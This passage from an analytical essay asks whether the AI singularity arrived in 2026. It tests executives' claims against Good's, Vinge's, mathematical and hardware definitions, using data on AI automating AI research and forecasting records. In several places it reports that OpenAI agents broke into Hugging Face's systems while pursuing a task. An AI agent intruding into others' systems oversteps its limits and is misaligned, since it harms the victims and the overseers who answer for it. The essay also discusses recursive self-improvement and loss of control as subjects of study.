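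Comparing companies is difficult for the same reason. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that people can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

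Their more serious worry is that existing pretrained models may already be capable enough to start Good's loop without any company crossing the threshold. They find it plausible that other kinds of training could turn one of these models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more intelligent systems under the same perplexity limit.

Perplexity reflects both the hardware and the algorithms used in pretraining, so it is a closer measure of capability than a transistor count. If it can still rank GPT-4.5 above o3, a measure of hardware alone is unlikely to show when an intelligence explosion begins. The share of AI research that AI systems perform, one of the quantities in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is closer to Good's idea but harder to measure.

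### A trigger and a definition

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support perplexity limits. They think even an incomplete limit that companies could partly evade would be useful as part of a larger set of rules, because people could improve it over time. Their position is consistent, since people can reasonably act on a number that isn't good enough to define an event.

A smoke alarm sometimes goes off because of burnt toast. People accept this because checking the kitchen is easy and missing a fire is dangerous. But nobody would define a fire as whatever sets off the alarm. The alarm is useful because someone then checks whether there is a fire.

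The European law uses compute roughly in this way. A company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the line. California's SB 53 puts the number in the definition itself, so a model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train is not a frontier model, whatever it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that this incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone.

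Regulators can also move a trigger as algorithms improve, as Anthropic suggested when it recommended a tenfold reduction. But moving the threshold in a definition of the singularity would change the singularity's date without any change in what happened. Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold each year and someone dates the singularity by the first run to pass 10²⁶ FLOPs. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would make that date about 17 months earlier.

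With transistors and synapses as the elements, machines met the product form of the density-speed inequality in the 1970s, too long ago for it to be a useful signal to start watching closely for Good's loop or signs of Vinge's greater minds. A
 signal based on machines approaching the brain's density and speed would still fit Vinge's view that brain-level hardware is a practical precondition, and it would not require the hardware to be sufficient.

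## How each definition judges the claims of 2026

The executives who talked about the singularity in 2026 were mostly reacting to what AI systems had done, such as solving open problems in mathematics and breaking into other companies' computers. They did not all have the same event in mind.

### The announcements

Marcus points out that Musk was already saying in January that the singularity had arrived. According to Shivam, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast on 23 March that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had effectively arrived. AGI usually means a machine with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks, and people usually treat it as a possible step before the singularity. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang instead defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company.

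On 20 May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for it.

Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Altman's remark, "We are now, like, in the singularity," came out three days later on the podcast Relentless, shortly after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him adding that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". Marcus's complaint about missing definitions applies to Altman's claim, because a listener cannot tell what Altman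 would have counted as evidence against it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. A literal exponential never produces a finite-time singularity.

The Week quotes Huang calling talk of the singularity "made up". In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), published the day after Musk's post, he urged Washington to stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy. Yet on 6 September he declared again that AGI had arrived, this time crediting OpenAI's new model Astra. His position is consistent if a human-level machine can arrive without an intelligence explosion following.

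Altman had been more guarded in writing. His June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", does say "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", a line that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes. But Altman also wrote that the "larval" self-improvement he saw was different from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. Although an event horizon is a point of no return, he described the process as gradual and thought people would get used to each new ability in turn.

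### What the critics disputed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Altman by citing Altman's own timetable. A month before the podcast, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which was still twenty months away. This is a fair objection if Altman meant Good's loop. If he meant only that progress had become very fast, Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, answered that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

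Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning from experience. He compared working with them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also remarked that a person can cross a black hole's horizon without noticing. If nothing looks different at the crossing, Altman's claim cannot be judged by whether life feels normal or transformed. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from anywhere on an exponential curve, so people at every date will think they live at the critical moment.

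The writer James Barrat agreed with Altman, saying the break-in showed AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, replied that the agents had been pursuing a task that people set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. But loss of control is not part of Good's definition or of the two claims to which Vinge reduced his position in 1998.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject the comparison between people and machines, arguing that there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at some things any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. Marcus also calls intelligence multidimensional, and doubts that our descendants will pick out one moment as the singularity.

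This objection is strong against anyone who needs to measure total intelligence, such as Kurzweil, whose threshold is a billion times all human intelligence. It is weaker against Good, who required a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, she is the better athlete however the judges weight the events. The weights matter only when each athlete wins some events, which is roughly how people and machines compare today. Chalmers's restatement of Good's argument requires even less than Good's definition, because it follows a single capacity such as programming.

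Riemer and Peter also point out that a model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. But Good's loop requires only a machine that can design a better successor, and a model with fixed settings could do that. Riemer and Peter's observation that people still start every round of training and engineering is more telling.

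### Good: how much AI research AI does

No ultraintelligent machine exists yet. Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage once listed ten things human-level AI should be able to do, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. In July Marcus judged that AI could do at most two of them. His count may be out of date, since in September OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so a machine that fails at one does not meet it.

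The share of AI research that machines now do matters more, because the explosion depends only on skill at designing machines. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

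Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the results allow a fair comparison between models but do not show that real training runs became 52 times faster.

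A harder test used an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each solution closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

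People still choose what to do next. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, acted as judge. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the colleague's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. These figures overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

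People at the leading companies still choose research goals, decide which results to trust and oversee the computing infrastructure. Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks the remaining part is the essential one. He accepts that AI systems can improve some of their own components. For example, AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying model. He compares this to the chemistry of life, where researchers can make many of a cell's parts but cannot assemble a living cell, partly because reactions that work separately can fail together. He also doubts that a system built to optimise a given objective can invent a new conceptual framework.

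Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through such inventions. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, a loop could make a lot of progress without a new framework. Klainerman's comparison also fits AI imperfectly, because people already connect the parts of AI research every day. It is uncertain how much of that work machines can take over.

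### Company thresholds

Anthropic's safety framework contains two tests of whether AI has begun to automate AI research. The first is whether a model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. The second is whether AI has caused a dramatic acceleration of progress, which Anthropic defines as a sustained doubling of the pace.

The company uses research tasks, staff judgement and outside testers to apply the substitution test. Before the release of Mythos Preview, METR and Epoch AI tested it on an unpublished machine-learning project. According to hugobowne, in *Section 2*, it rediscovered four of the project's five key insights, while an earlier model rediscovered two. However, it was poor at judging ideas and drew overconfident conclusions. Its successor, Mythos 5, also failed the substitution test. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, METR thought Mythos 5 probably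 could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

For the acceleration test, Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a capability index and checks whether new models rise above the long-run trend. Mythos 5 had the highest score so far but was on the trend line, which Anthropic took as continued improvement rather than compounding acceleration. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either.

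The verdict became harder to defend in November. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that the company could not be confident of this after METR's report. The estimate applied to a newer internal model, though thezvi considers the two models reasonably close. The objection seems right, because an estimate of 1.9 that might be as high as 3 cannot rule out a factor of 2.

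Even a clear doubling would not amount to Good's explosion, which requires the machines' contribution to keep growing from one generation to the next. The singularity has not arrived by his definition, and Hassabis's word "foothills" fits the evidence better than Altman's word "in".

### Vinge: forecasts that were too low

AI progress has recently surprised nearly everyone who tried to predict it, which might suggest that people have reached Vinge's prediction horizon. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to be 80 percent reliable by the end of 2026 on tasks that take a person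 three hours. It reached that level in April.

The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, such as Navier–Stokes. The median answer was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

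But most of the errors were in the same direction, and Todd could explain his own. He had not known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. After he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, his forecasts became more accurate.

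Todd found that simple corrections could make other people's AI forecasts useful. Anyone who allowed six to eighteen months for what AI company leaders expected within six would have done pretty well. Progress has also run at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on economic output or employment by now. Such corrections would not help past Vinge's horizon, because the models behind the forecasts would have failed.

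Machines have become good forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting world events, and that other AIs came second and fifth. For now this helps people predict further ahead, since they can read the AIs' forecasts and reasoning.

These forecasters appear weaker at conditional questions, which ask what would happen if somebody took a certain action. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts say that AI is still worse at these questions than the best human forecasters. Conditional questions matter most for Vinge's "freedom to establish initial conditions", because people can use that freedom only if they can tell where different choices lead.

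The singularity has therefore not yet happened under Vinge's definition either. For that to change, forecasts would have to fail over short periods even after forecasters had corrected for known errors, and greater-than-human minds would have to be the cause. Vinge said he would be surprised if such minds arrived after 2030, so his forecast has four years left.

### The mathematical definition: the missing records

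Seth's remark about exponential curves does not apply to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, because its doubling times keep shrinking and observers can measure that. But it is easy to find shrinkage in a few data points. By Shivam's release dates, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next frontier model followed 186 days later, and another came 73 days after that. Each gap was about 40 percent of the one before. If that pattern had continued, the next gaps would have been about 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many models would have come out within seven weeks. Instead, the gaps averaged about 60 days in 2026.

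Releases are also a poor measure of generations, since companies choose release dates and version numbers partly for marketing. The length of tasks that AI can complete is a better measure. Anthropic writes that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But the three Claude models it gives as examples could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later, and twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The first rise is about 22-fold and the second is eightfold, so the doubling time between these models grew from less than three months to four. The trend across all companies' models may well have sped up, but the result depends on which models one includes.

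Testing for a finite-time singularity would require records that no company has published in full. They would need to include the date on which each generation of AI began to contribute to the next, the capability of each generation on a scale fixed in advance, and how much computing power and staff the company added in between. Without the last item, progress due to bigger budgets could look like a feedback loop. Ord's theorem concerns infinitely many generations, and any records would cover only finitely many, so they could support the hypothesis but never establish it. Evidence that generation times have a minimum above zero would refute it.

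Economic data would be easier to get. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the best sign of explosive growth would be the real interest rate, meaning the return on government bonds after inflation. As a rule of thumb, he expects each extra percentage point of growth to add about a point to real rates. If investors believed in growth of 10 percent a year, real rates would be near 10 percent, but they are not. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of this to AI companies' spending on data centres. He also cites a study in which Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell on average around major model releases, as if investors were disappointed.

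Interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors may be as wrong as the forecasters Todd scored. Besides, growth of 10 percent a year would be extraordinary but still exponential. Only a growth rate that kept rising fast enough would point to a finite-time singularity.

### The hardware threshold: several verdicts at once

Whether machines have passed a hardware threshold depends on which threshold is used. They satisfied the product form of the density-speed inequality in the 1970s and passed Carlsmith's estimates for one brain by 2018. Whether they satisfy the joint form still depends on what one counts. Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times humanity, or 10³⁵ calculations per second, is still far off. Reaching it would take about two billion billion of Nvidia's newest chips.

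None of these verdicts depends on what happened in 2026. When Huang announced that Astra had achieved AGI, he wrote that it had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. Anyone judging by hardware would have had to cut their estimate by two thirds, but the correction gave no reason to revise a judgment based on what Astra could do.

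| Definition | Verdict now | Evidence used | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Not arrived | Marcus's count of tasks; machines' uneven abilities | A machine that far surpasses the best people at every intellectual activity |
| Good: intelligence explosion | Not arrived, though AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic's records; METR's estimate | Several generations of machines, each designing a better designer without human direction |
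| Vinge: prediction horizon | Not arrived | Todd's scoring; forecasting contests | Corrected forecasts fail even over short periods because greater minds drive events |
| Finite-time singularity | No good evidence for it | Gaps between models; task lengths; interest rates | Generation times that keep shrinking towards zero while total gains keep growing |
| Density-speed inequality, product form | Arrived in the 1970s | Transistor counts and clock speeds of early Intel chips | A different choice of elements |
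| Density-speed inequality, joint form | Depends on what one counts | Density of chips, racks and brains | An agreed rule for counting, or much denser racks |
| One brain's computing power | Arrived between 2002 and 2018 | Supercomputer scores; Carlsmith's range | A much higher estimate for the brain |
| Kurzweil: a billion times humanity | Not arrived | Speed of current chips | 10³⁵ calculations per second from one year's spending |

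### Measuring the speed-up

Anthropic's acceleration test suggests another way to make Good's idea measurable. One could estimate how long researchers would need to make a given amount of AI progress without AI, then divide by how long they take with AI. If progress that would take a year without AI takes six months with it, the speed-up is 2.

Measuring how much machines speed up the design of their successors keeps more of Good's meaning than counting hardware does. A chip that only forecasts the weather has a speed-up of 1, however dense and fast it is. The measure also includes better algorithms, which a transistor count leaves out. But one reading is not enough to identify Good's explosion, which would require the speed-up to rise because each machine helps more than the last. A laboratory whose speed-up stays at 2 does ten years' work every five years, without accelerating further.

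The speed-up is much harder to measure than density, mainly because nobody can observe the same laboratory working without AI. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to estimate how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

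Progress also speeds up less than output per person does. Suppose staff become four times faster at tasks that used to fill two-thirds of a project, while the remaining third, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The project now takes half its original time (a sixth plus a third), so it is only twice as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

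A company must then decide how much of any acceleration to credit to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores, and the model scored above the trend line on the capability index. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the gains came from human research. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the research details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail, but the public could not check the attribution.

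Outside commentators disagreed about whether progress had accelerated. The writer Ramez Naam compared Mythos Preview with models from every company and found that Claude had only gone from trailing OpenAI to narrowly leading it. The commentator thezvi argued that the right comparison was with earlier Claude models, and that on this basis the trend had broken. Both used benchmark scores, but Naam was measuring the whole industry's progress and thezvi was measuring one company's.

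The index also lags, because a new model's score reflects help from earlier models, and its own effect on research appears only in its successors' scores some months later. Anthropic releases a new model about every two months, so it could release one or two more before the index showed that the first had doubled the pace.
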